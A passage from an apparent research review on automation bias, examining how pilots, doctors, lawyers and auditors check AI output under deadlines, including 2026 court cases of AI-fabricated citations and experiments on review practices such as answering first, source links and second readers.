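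Papers often cite another figure, a 26 per cent increase in the risk of a wrong decision when a decision-support system gives wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues attribute it to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, but other papers attribute it to Goddard's earlier review, which is probably the original source.

This is a relative increase. If doctors would make 20 wrong decisions in 100 cases without the system, wrong advice would raise the number to about 25, and if they would make 50, it would rise to 63. The pooled studies cover tasks as different as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs, so the average may not describe any one task well.

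Neither figure includes the mistakes that good advice prevented, so neither can show whether a system is worth using.

General practitioners (GPs) also give AI advice considerable weight. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pálfi and colleagues in which GPs assessed patients' cancer risk with an AI system, and the average weight of advice was about 0.54.

A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues comes closer to the work of a lawyer who reads an AI summary. In a simulation, primary-care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients. The researchers had planted errors in some of the drafts, and the doctors left many of them in. An associate who edits an AI-drafted memo runs the same risk, because it is easy to improve the wording without checking the facts.

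In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors who received faulty advice from a language model diagnosed less accurately than doctors who received sound advice. This comparison measures how much the model's errors reduce accuracy among doctors who use it. A firm deciding whether to adopt a tool would also need to know how well its lawyers do without one.

### How far does experience help?

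Experienced people sometimes rely less on automated advice, as they did in Rosbach's study of pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder, in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when a decision-support system gave a different one.

Changing a diagnosis isn't necessarily a mistake, though. If the system is right more often than a junior doctor but less often than a senior one, the junior doctor should defer to it more. To show that experience protects people, researchers need to count how often each group follows wrong advice.

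In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In 2005, researchers gave experienced air traffic controllers a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers detected the conflict than when they had worked without the device.

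The luggage experiments may overstate the benefit of experience, because the students and professional screeners worked under different conditions. Huegli and colleagues cite an earlier study by Goh and colleagues in which students missed most of the knives when the system highlighted the wrong place. The professional screeners lost only about 8 points. The students searched greyscale images, whereas the professionals had colour, which makes prohibited items easier to find. The students' system was also looking for knives, so a highlight in the wrong place was more misleading.

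Experience may help more when a system fails to flag something. The explosives detector flagged 75 per cent of the bombs, while the screeners found 90 to 93 per cent, depending on the group. Even if they confirmed every correct alarm, they must have found roughly 10 to 12 of the 16 bombs that the detector missed. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to training, which teaches screeners to recognise a bomb's wires, detonator and power source.

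The screeners still missed up to six of those 16 bombs. No group worked without a detector, so we can't tell whether the screeners would have missed the same bombs unaided. Skitka's experiment included an unaided group, so it gives stronger evidence that an aid can cause omissions.

Confidence may explain part of the effect of experience. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, who found that people tend to follow automation when they trust it more than their own judgement. A senior corporate lawyer might therefore question an odd change-of-control clause but too readily accept a summary of a pension scheme, which is outside their field.

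Knowledge also helps little if people don't look at the evidence. The pilots knew that a fire warning needed confirmation, but shut down the engine anyway. An experienced patent lawyer may know that licences are often amended and still not search for an amendment when the summary seems complete.

### How does deal review compare?

Deal lawyers generally discover mistakes later than pilots do, and each check takes them longer. In the table comparing the settings, the entries on feedback and harm describe the usual situation and are not measurements from the experiments.

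| Setting | Speed of feedback | How often the system errs | What a check involves | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit | Often minutes, from the aircraft's response | 12 of 100 events in Skitka's experiment; probably far less often in service | A look at other instruments | Passengers and crew, including the pilot |
| Airport security | Fast for inserted test images; perhaps never for a real knife | Advanced detectors miss 10 to 25 per cent of explosives and have false alarm rates of 6 to 20 per cent, according to Huegli and colleagues | A search of the rest of the image, or of the bag itself | Passengers and crew |
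| Medicine | From minutes to years, depending on the illness | Varies with the system and the task | Anything from rereading a record to ordering another test | The patient |
| Deal review | Often months or years after closing | Varies with the tool and the type of document | Minutes to read a linked clause; possibly hours to find a separate document | The buyer and its investors, and sometimes the adviser through a claim |

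Slow feedback may be the most important difference. A screener who misses an inserted test image can find out while they still remember the bag, but a lawyer who misses a side letter may work on several more deals before anyone discovers it.

The experiments provide less evidence about whether people check more carefully when a mistake would hurt them. Pilots in a simulator don't face the danger they would in a real aircraft. That danger might make them more careful, or even quicker to act on a fire warning. A deal lawyer's position is different again, because the client bears most of the loss.

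## What happens when lawyers, auditors and deal teams review AI output in a hurry?

A brief search found no published experiment in which deal teams reviewed AI summaries against a deadline, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from two court cases in 2026, experiments with law students, research on auditors, and deals that did not involve AI. In both court cases, lawyers filed text that an AI tool had made up, although their firms required them to check AI-generated text. In one case, they had ten days to do a check that would have taken minutes.

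### An emergency motion in New York

On 18 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote to a US bankruptcy judge to apologise for a court filing. The law firm represents the provisional liquidators in charge of the assets of Prince Global Holdings, a British Virgin Islands company. On 9 April it had filed an emergency motion under Chapter 15 of US bankruptcy law, which lets foreign liquidators ask an American court for help. The motion asked, in part, for an order before the other side received any notice.

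Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing law firm, found the errors. According to Legal Cheek, it told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the apology, learned of the problem on Thursday 16 April. He called Boies Schiller on Friday to thank them and apologise. On Saturday he wrote to the judge, and his firm filed a corrected motion.

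The firm already had rules against this mistake. Before its lawyers can use AI tools, they must complete two training modules, where they are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires them to check every AI answer and citation independently. The firm also reviews citations in general, whether or not anyone has used AI. Dietderich told the court that people had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had missed the errors. The second failure is more troubling for deal teams, because they also rely on a later reader to catch what an earlier one missed.

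The letter's schedule of corrections has 42 entries, though Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) gives the number as "roughly 40". Only 21 concern the emergency motion. The rest concern related filings, such as the petition and two declarations, and the firm does not believe that AI caused those errors. Even in the motion, the firm attributes some errors wholly or partly to people. The schedule does not separate AI errors from human ones, so an outsider cannot tell how many the AI made.

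Many of the corrections change only a page number, volume or year, but others are more serious. The corrected motion drops the claim that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code permits relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without notice to the other side. That claim supported the request for urgent treatment, and a lawyer could have checked it against the Code.

The motion was urgent, but Dietderich does not blame the deadline in his letter. He also does not say who drafted the motion, which tool they used, how many hours they had or how the citation review worked. The letter is consistent with a reviewer running out of time halfway through the citations, or with one checking all of them carelessly.

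Another explanation, suggested in Above the Law, is that people join the work later as AI takes over more of the drafting, and may edit a document less heavily because it already looks finished. This is a commentator's guess, and he acknowledges that he does not know how much of the firm's work AI does.

### A letter to the High Court in London

*Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, a case involving the law firm Pinsent Masons, left a much fuller record. The judge, Mullen (2026), used 59 pages of AI chats, along with emails and witness statements, to reconstruct how the firm came to quote a non-existent rule to the court.

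The firm had applied to transfer the cases of an insolvency practitioner who was changing jobs, and to release him from liability for his work on them. On 20 March 2026 the court asked what power it had to grant that release in liquidations. A junior associate put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting.

The program's first answer cited rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules, which concerns the inspection of court files. The associate then suggested rule 12.37, and the program produced a paragraph (5) that expressly allowed the release. The real paragraph (5) covers something else. When the associate asked for the exact words, the program returned an invented quotation and a recommendation to check it on the government's legislation website. The associate emailed the quotation to a senior associate without mentioning AI.

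The senior associate had once searched the legislation for such a power and found none. She assumed her colleague had found what she had missed, much as a pilot who gets a false warning may assume he has overlooked something. She did not look up the rule.

On 30 March the junior associate, back from holiday, had the program draft a letter to the court and sent the draft to the senior associate and the partner in charge a little after noon. The partner assumed the quotation was accurate and replied at 1.10pm that the letter was "good to go". The senior associate approved it an hour later after a cursory review, because she thought the partner had already checked it.

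From 2.27pm the junior associate kept asking the program what the rule said and where the quotation had come from. One reply wrongly gave the associate's earlier message as the source. Several replies included advice to check the official text, the last at 2.42pm with a note that this would take only a few minutes. The associate sent the letter at 2.51pm. They had removed the quotation marks but still introduced the text with "which provides as follows".

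Mullen knew the rules well enough to be surprised. He looked up the paragraph and searched the rest of the rules for its wording, but found nothing. On 14 April the court asked the firm to explain. The junior associate went back to the program and eventually pasted in the whole of rule 12.37. This time the program correctly replied that the quotation appeared nowhere in the rule and that the firm should say so frankly.

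The firm instead told the court that the text was a "summary conclusion" from several provisions. The senior associate had suggested this explanation, believing her colleague had done some research. She wrote that the text was a summary drawn from "X Y and Z", and the junior associate pasted her message into the program, which replaced the letters with provisions.

Pinsent Masons later referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. In his judgment of 22 May, Mullen treated that referral and his own public criticism as a sufficient response. He made no final findings about the lawyers, and the junior associate had given no statement.

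### How much did time pressure matter?

Even allowing for the associate's holiday, a shortage of calendar time is hard to blame, because ten days passed between the court's question and the first letter. On the last afternoon, the associate spent a quarter of an hour asking the program about a text that anyone can read online for free. In terms of the inequality p × d × L > c, the check would have taken little time and was almost certain to expose the error, so someone rationing their time sensibly would have made it.

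The approvals look more like a case of people assuming the work had been checked. The senior associate relied on the partner and the partner relied on the draft, but nobody had done the research behind it. Another week might not have helped, because neither saw a reason to read the rule. They also approved the letter before the program's last warnings appeared, and the junior associate did not pass those warnings on.

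Urgency had a clearer role in the second letter, which the firm sent the day after the court's email. The senior associate told the court that "in the urgency to find a solution" she had made assumptions about her colleague's approach. She noticed that the reference to paragraph (5) was confusing but did not investigate, and she did not show the letter to the partner.

She was describing her own mistake, so she had an obvious reason to mention pressure. Similar caution applies to a Delaware case in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, where one lawyer said he had received a faulty brief at the last minute. Mullen assumed that the Pinsent Masons lawyers were under pressure but did not measure it. Neither case includes a comparable group of lawyers who did the same work with more time, so neither can show what difference the pressure made.

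### Why court cases are a poor count of deal errors

Damien Charlotin, who catalogues court cases with AI fabrications, has recorded over a thousand, according to Above the Law. The catalogue includes only fabrications that somebody discovered, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI, so it gives no error rate for courts and is an even worse guide to deals.

An opponent in court has a reason to check a filing and can do so because statutes and judgments are public. Boies Schiller found the errors in the New York motion within about a week. No opponent checks a buyer's diligence summary. The seller usually doesn't see it, and might welcome an omission that keeps the price up. Outsiders can't compare it with the contracts because the data room is confidential.

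An error in a deal summary may come to light only if the overlooked clause takes effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that lawyers make 100 serious errors in court filings and 100 in deal summaries. If opponents and judges find 60 of the errors in filings, all 60 are likely to become public. If the overlooked clause takes effect after closing in 20 of the deals, and the buyer traces its loss to the summary in half of those, only ten errors come to light, and the parties may settle some of those disputes privately. Two equally careless groups of lawyers could therefore have very different public records.

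The Pinsent Masons case shows how much luck can matter in catching an error, even in court. Nobody opposed the application, and courts almost always decide such applications without a hearing. A judge who knew the rules less well might have accepted the quotation.

Court cases also over-represent fabrications, because a reader can search for a cited case and find that it does not exist. A brief that leaves out an unhelpful judgment attracts less attention. Omissions are likely to be the greater problem in deal summaries.

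The court cases may, however, overstate the risk of fabrication in a deal. The program at Pinsent Masons fabricated the rule when answering from what it called general knowledge, but gave an accurate account once it had the actual text. A diligence tool normally works from the contract itself, so its summary should contain fewer fabrications.

A few stories describe AI output causing trouble before a deal closes, but they concern sellers' answers to buyers' questions rather than summaries that buyers relied on. Fasken's *The AI Due Diligence Dilemma*, a bulletin from a Canadian law firm, repeats two examples from PitchBook, a financial data company. An investor withdrew from a sale after receiving answers that management had plainly left to AI. Another deal collapsed after the buyer discovered that a founder had used ChatGPT to explain his company's growth.

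Fasken describes the evidence for such withdrawals as anecdotal but growing. Nobody can judge how common the withdrawals are without a count of the deals in which AI-written answers didn't concern buyers. It is also unclear from either story whether the answers were wrong. The buyers may have worried that managers who needed a chatbot to describe their own business did not understand it.

### Trials with law students

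In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned 59 law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. They graded the good work as well as the mistakes, without knowing who had used AI. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Daniel Schwarcz and other researchers later tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, 127 students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent, a tool that retrieves legal sources before it answers. Their work with o1-preview contained some fabrications, while their work with Vincent contained about as many as their work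 without AI. Access to sources seems to have helped, as it did when the associate in London pasted in the rule.

Another trial addressed the worry that people who start with AI never properly understand the material. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that, among about 100 law students, those who used AI in the early stages later understood the legal principles no worse than those who did not, and that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 per cent. This is mildly reassuring for a lawyer who reads the summary first, but a student can understand a principle and still fail to notice that a summary omits a side letter.

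Of these experiments, the one most like contract review used complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students a one-sentence AI summary of a complaint, AI highlighting of important passages, both, or neither. The students had to identify text in the complaint and judge the complaint's quality.

Highlighting reduced the time students took to answer questions about the complaints by 30 per cent, without a measurable loss of quality. Summaries changed neither speed nor quality, and highlighting with a summary saved less time than highlighting alone. If students had read the summaries instead of the complaints, they should have finished sooner, so it seems they kept reading, perhaps because a one-sentence summary could not answer the questions. A two-page contract summary would give a hurried reader more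 opportunity to stop at the summary. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers.

Nielsen and colleagues also describe a small study by Norkute and colleagues in which two employees with legal training checked AI summaries of complaints for correctness and style. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced a summary, their average time per complaint fell from 148 to 83 seconds, and they said they trusted the summaries more. To judge whether this was an improvement, one would need to know how many errors they caught with and without the highlighting, because greater trust could easily lead reviewers to miss more.

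*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. A court can give a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a claim, so no opponent points out mistakes, as in the London case. The researchers built an assistant for reviewing these judgments in debt cases and tested it in a randomised trial. People who used it worked faster and made fewer mistakes, which the paper describes as possibly a first for a legal task.

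The same paper cites a test by Tan and colleagues in which four software lawyers saved a lot of time reviewing dataset licences. A deal lawyer would recognise that work, but four people is a very small sample, and the test did not measure whether accuracy changed.

These trials mainly treat time as an outcome by recording how long people take. Testing the effect of deadlines would require giving some participants too little time and comparing their mistakes with those of participants who had enough.

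### When reviewers have the wrong error rate

A reviewer's beliefs about a tool can affect how much they check its output, even when the time available stays the same. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, tested reviews of AI-drafted briefs that had an error rate of 30 per cent. When the instructions gave the correct rate, all 40 reviews included at least one look-up of the underlying facts, but when the instructions gave a rate of 3 per cent, 29 of 40 included none.

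In the group with the false rate, a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none in the other group. Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. But each error that got through counted as 600 minutes lost under the instructions, so the expected loss was 0.225 × 600, or 135 minutes. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if each error counted as less than about an hour and a half.

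The reviewers appear to have been AI models working from written instructions, so these percentages do not describe lawyers. The experiment is more useful for showing how the inequality p × d × L > c works when p is wrong by a factor of ten. Every review that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so the ability to spot errors was not the problem. Skitka reached a similar conclusion about her students in the flight simulator.

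Lawyers seldom know how often an AI tool makes mistakes on a given task. *From Process to Evidence* points out that a lawyer without measured error rates for a particular tool and task has no good basis for checking less. She must therefore check everything or accept a significant risk. Her past experience may not settle the matter, because AI companies keep changing their models, sometimes without changing the name. On the night before signing, she may not have time to check everything.

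### Auditors and tight time budgets

Auditors have long worked under strict time limits. Firms usually set a time budget for each part of an audit, and staff sign off each step when they finish it. In surveys going back to the 1970s, many auditors admitted signing off steps they had not completed, and researchers have linked this to tight budgets. The true frequency is uncertain because auditors may not admit to it.

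Linda McDaniel reported in 1990 that auditors in an experiment worked faster but less effectively when they were under greater time pressure.

Premature sign-off in auditing is a useful comparison for deal teams because a skipped step carries the same initials in the audit file as a completed one. If a deal team adds a "checked" column to its table of contracts, a partner cannot tell from a tick whether an associate read the clause or only the summary. The tick could even make things worse by giving the partner a reason not to read the clause.

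Other audit research suggests that professionals sometimes give AI too little weight. In 2022 Benjamin Commerford and colleagues published an experiment in which auditors received evidence that contradicted a client's accounting estimate. The auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Psychologists call this tendency algorithm aversion.

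This could be compatible with automation bias, because the auditors had received an unwelcome challenge to the client's figures, whereas a lawyer who accepts a clean summary can move on. Both reactions would suit a team that wants the deal to go ahead. Commerford's experiment was not about deadlines, so we don't know whether time pressure strengthens this pattern.

### What deals without AI suggest

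Barclays' purchase of Lehman Brothers' US business shows how a deal team can make a costly error late at night without any AI. In September 2008, a few days after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, Barclays' lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb had until midnight to file a list of the contracts Barclays would take over. They received it that evening as a spreadsheet, with hidden rows containing 179 contracts Barclays did not want.

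A junior lawyer reformatted the spreadsheet and converted it to a PDF, and the hidden rows reappeared as ordinary entries. The lawyers discovered the mistake only after the court had approved the sale, and in October they asked the court to exclude the 179 contracts.

The list changed during a clerical step that few people would think to check, not because anyone misread a contract. The PDF looked complete to anyone who had not seen the original. Counting the contracts before and after the conversion would have exposed the problem. The midnight deadline left little time for that, but a lawyer who does not know about the hidden rows could make the same mistake with a week to spare.

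Studies of many deals don't depend on one memorable story, but they cannot show what went wrong in each case. In 2019 the accounting researcher Daniel Wangerin reported that buyers who did less diligence tended to have worse results after the acquisition. In the SS&C Intralinks study, deals of medium length did best, which only partly fits that pattern. Both results are correlations, and a buyer who hurries to win an auction may also overpay, which could explain some of the worse results.

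Shortening diligence with AI will not necessarily harm deals. In older deals, fewer days usually meant less reading, but a team with a good AI tool might cover more documents in less time. *AI in deals* (Sekhon, 2026) is a practitioner's article on the website of Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to lawyers. Sekhon writes that tasks which recently took days or dozens of lawyer hours can now take hours or minutes, subject to expert review, but that AI still misses issues an experienced lawyer would spot. If he is right, a short diligence period is most dangerous when it leaves experienced lawyers too little time for that review.

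## Which review practices make people catch more AI errors?

People accept fewer wrong AI answers when they have to think about a question before seeing the AI's answer. This practice has the strongest evidence. Links to source passages can also help if people open them. Warning people that the tool makes mistakes can prompt more checking, but the evidence on telling them they are responsible is mixed. Most of these results come from students and online workers, and researchers have tested only a few of these practices under time pressure.

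### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A lawyer can read the relevant clause and write down an answer before opening the AI summary. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think a decision through instead of accepting the first plausible answer. It should reduce anchoring, because the lawyer has an independent reading to compare with the summary.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of cognitive forcing with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a substitute of similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified this ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. In the three cognitive forcing versions, workers had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it,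 or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the wrong ingredient it recommended in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for the three forcing groups together. They chose the right ingredient in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for the forcing groups and 49 per cent for people without AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

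Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals (57 per cent with it, 56 per cent without). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that the forcing groups did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67 per cent compared with 72. Forcing therefore makes most sense when a missed error would do much more harm than a needless check.

The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly from one another. People found the system more complex with forcing, and those who liked it best tended to do worst when the system was wrong. A lawyer in a hurry has reason to skip this step, so a firm might have its software withhold the summary until the lawyer enters an answer.

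Answering before seeing the AI's verdict did not significantly improve accuracy in one of a later set of experiments. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. Sometimes the participants saw the AI's verdict beside the photographs. At other times they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. Accuracy was about 92 per cent with the first method and 93 per cent with the second.

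People who saw a wrong verdict after answering usually rejected it. But in 26 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so they had no reason to look again. Including these cases, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer 38 per cent of the time under the second method and 28 per cent under the first.

A deal team under pressure could easily do the same, comparing its own table with the AI's and discussing only the differences. If a confusing definition misleads both the associate and the model, the two tables will agree. The team would have to recheck some of the matching entries to find such errors.

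Kokje and colleagues also let participants choose whether to see the AI's verdict. Participants asked for it in 27 per cent of trials and followed it more readily when they had asked. Having the choice did not improve overall accuracy either, partly because they missed correct advice they had not requested.

Results are less clear for forcing questions about longer AI output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people were given five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before reviewing a draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

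The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the "what if" group accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. But participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so asking lawyers which questions they prefer is not a good way for a firm to choose between them.

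A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the odds of accurate feedback that the group without questions had. It also shows people doing better on faulty drafts than on sound ones, while the raw results show the opposite. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. The assumptions questions would then have helped more than the raw comparison suggests, but the paper does not resolve the conflict.

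Having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion has held up fairly well under time pressure. In the larger experiment by Swaroop's team, over-reliance was lower when people answered first than when they saw the suggestion first, by 5 percentage points without timers and 15 with them. Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments also favoured giving advice after the search.

Writing down an answer first adds perhaps a minute if the lawyer was going to read the clause anyway, but it adds the full 12 minutes assumed earlier for checking a contract if the lawyer would otherwise have read only the summary.

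### Links and highlights

A link to the source passage lowers c, the cost of the check, in the inequality p × d × L > c. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions. Each person saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta, some right and some wrong. The answers came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources.

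When AI answers linked to sources, people relied more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. A deal team would want this effect, and few other features produce it. However, the sources were ordinary websites, and reading them would usually take less effort than tracing a defined term through a licence.

Links help only if people open them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI search in which people rarely did. A link may also reassure readers who don't click on it. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do and Weisz, 2024), 104 participants rated an answer as more trustworthy when it had reference numbers or when the interface highlighted the relevant parts of the source. Under a deadline, a lawyer may see a row of links and treat the summary as already checked.

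Highlights can make review faster but less careful. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlights the key facts in a question and the matching words in its answer. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to maths and reading questions were right, some with highlights and some without. They had up to two minutes per answer.

Students with highlights took an average of 47 seconds, compared with 62 for the others. They accepted 84 per cent of the right answers, compared with 79 per cent, but caught only 55 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 72 per cent. If the two groups were about the same size, the drop in errors caught is roughly 2.6 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance. The gain on right answers is less than one standard error.

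If these rates applied to a table of 300 entries with six errors, highlights would save about 75 minutes and avoid about 17 false alarms, but the reviewer would miss 2.7 errors on average instead of 1.7. *HoT* estimates that highlights improve accuracy over a realistic mix of answers, because most answers are right. This estimate weights false alarms and missed errors equally. In a deal, a false alarm usually adds a few minutes of reading, while missing a termination right can lose the buyer a customer.

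Links don't reveal omissions, but *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a prototype that can reveal some of them. The prototype compares each fact in a list from a deposition (a witness's sworn testimony before trial) with the summary. It highlights facts that the summary omits and statements that the cited passage does not fully support. In one example, the summary gives the value of a "life insurance policy" as $10 million, but the cited passage contains only the amount.

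A deal lawyer could use such a list to see that a summary omits a consent requirement. But a list that covers only the licence will not contain the terms of a side letter in another folder. Checking the summary against every item on an incomplete list could also make the reviewer more confident than before. A test with real reviewers would have to include facts missing from both the list and the summary.

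### Explanations and marks of uncertainty

People often take an explanation as a sign of competence, although it should help them notice faulty reasoning. In the Theta experiment, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Explanations increased reliance on right answers more than sources did, so they might have looked better in a test that counted only correct answers.

Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. A lawyer can look for such contradictions in a few seconds. If a summary gives a notice period of ninety days in one line and ten in another, at least one of them needs checking.

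Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they let a person verify the answer. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues fit that argument, since people caught more errors when the AI drew a route that visibly crossed a wall. The equivalent for contracts is a quotation of the clause beside its defined terms. A paragraph on why the clause is low-risk gives the reader more reasons to accept that rating without making it easier to check.

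Time pressure may make explanations more harmful. In Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, people who saw ChatGPT's explanations became worse at telling right advice from wrong when they had only 30 seconds. A deal team with little time would probably do better to read the clause than the tool's explanation of its answer.

Uncertainty marks flag the answers in which the system has low confidence. If the marks are accurate, reviewers can concentrate on the entries that are more likely to be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version in which the AI gave its confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure, but this did not work significantly better than an explanation alone. Kim and colleagues report that in later research on language models, some kinds of uncertainty marks improved reliance and others did not.

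Extra numbers can also confuse people. In another face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues let 77 people request a score showing how similar the AI considered the two faces. People requested it in 13 per cent of trials, apparently when they doubted the AI's verdict. They then tended to reject the verdict even when it was right, and did worse than in trials where they had not requested the score.

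Lawyers on a deal could save many hours by reading only the entries the model marks as uncertain, but they could then miss mistakes in the unmarked ones. If the model never received the side letter to the surgical-camera licence, nothing in its input would lead it to mark its accurate summary of the licence as uncertain.

### A second reader, human or machine

A second reviewer can catch what the first missed only by looking at something the first didn't or by reading more carefully. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that two-person flight crews in a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues were as prone to automation bias as individuals. The crew members shared the same automated aid, much as a partner and an associate share the same summary.

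Some second readers also do not read very closely. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 30 people checked each of 120 short summaries for errors. Each person also received one example with an obvious hallucination (a false statement). The researchers excluded everyone who missed it, which left 19 to 22 judgements per summary, so more than a quarter of the people assigned to each summary had failed an easy check.

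Reviewers can also report errors that do not exist. In another part of that study, people marked the exact words they thought were wrong. Experts checked 60 of these marks, 20 of each of three types, and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that people marked information as wrong when they could not quickly find it in a long source text. A hurried second reader in a data room might query many correct entries and leave the first reader with less time.

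An independent second reading should work better than a review of the first reader's notes. The second lawyer would read the contract without seeing the summary or the first lawyer's answer, and a third person would settle any differences. This takes as long as the first reading, so teams usually give it up first near signing. The face-matching results suggest a second reading would still miss errors when both lawyers misread the same difficult clause.

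A second AI takes far less time and can be very accurate on a narrow task. *AtomCite* (2026) presents software that checks whether a cited page supports a claim. In a test on naturally occurring errors, two people compared claims with images of the cited pages without seeing the software's verdicts. AtomCite caught between 97.3 and 98.6 per cent of the errors on which both people agreed. Every error it missed was a claim with partial support.

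The test left out claims on which the two people disagreed. These are likely among the hardest, so the catch rate in practice could be lower. Dropped qualifications are also a form of partial support, and a checker given only the cited page would not find the side letter to the camera licence.

In the same study, the scoring method could change which checker ranked higher. Before people reviewed the automatic labels used for scoring, a simpler checker that read only the extracted text seemed better than one that looked at the page image. Some of the simpler checker's false alarms matched mistakes in those labels and were counted as correct. A law firm that uses one AI to grade another could choose the worse tool for the same reason.

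Agreement between systems is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. If three systems are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they are right about 93 per cent of the time when all three give the same yes-or-no answer. If they always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds nothing, and they are still right only 70 per cent of the time. In Shah and colleagues' work on replaced standards, three checkers from different companies all missed many more errors when given the same faulty register, so buying models from different suppliers does not guarantee independence.

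In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how agreement among AI advisers affected 348 people. The participants made predictions about income, reoffending and dating, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answers. Small panels improved accuracy compared with a single adviser, but larger ones brought no further gain. People over-relied on the advisers when most or all of them agreed. A single dissent reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

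Those advisers were simple statistical models, with explanations written by GPT-4o, so the size of the effect may differ for legal AI. The finding about dissent still suggests that software that combines several checks should show the reviewer any disagreement instead of reporting only the majority's answer. A team may be tempted to hide minority warnings in the last hours before signing because each takes time to resolve.

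### Warnings and responsibility in a hiring experiment

Firms can also try to get people to review more carefully without changing the software. Kupfer and colleagues tested two kinds of instruction on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title.

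An overview page showed the AI's ratings. For each applicant, participants could open a profile, more detailed pages about qualifications and personality, and a transcript of the applicant's chatbot conversation. The planted errors were visible in the profiles and detail pages but not on the overview page.

Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to verify the ratings. Another read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, and that they were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

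For the first job, people with the error warning opened an average of 15.2 detail pages, significantly more than the 8.3 opened by people with only basic instructions. People with the responsibility message opened 10.5, which was not significantly more than 8.3. For the second job, the warned group spent 32 seconds on the chatbot transcripts, compared with 15 seconds for the basic group. This was the only statistically significant increase in checking for that job, but the transcripts could not reveal the planted errors.

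Neither message significantly improved people's choice of applicants. On average, people in every group chose between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants, which left little room for improvement. People who opened more of the profile and detail pages chose better, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49, but this may simply be because conscientious people do both. The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly, but one item in that rating asked whether people had considered all the information, so the rating partly measured checking.

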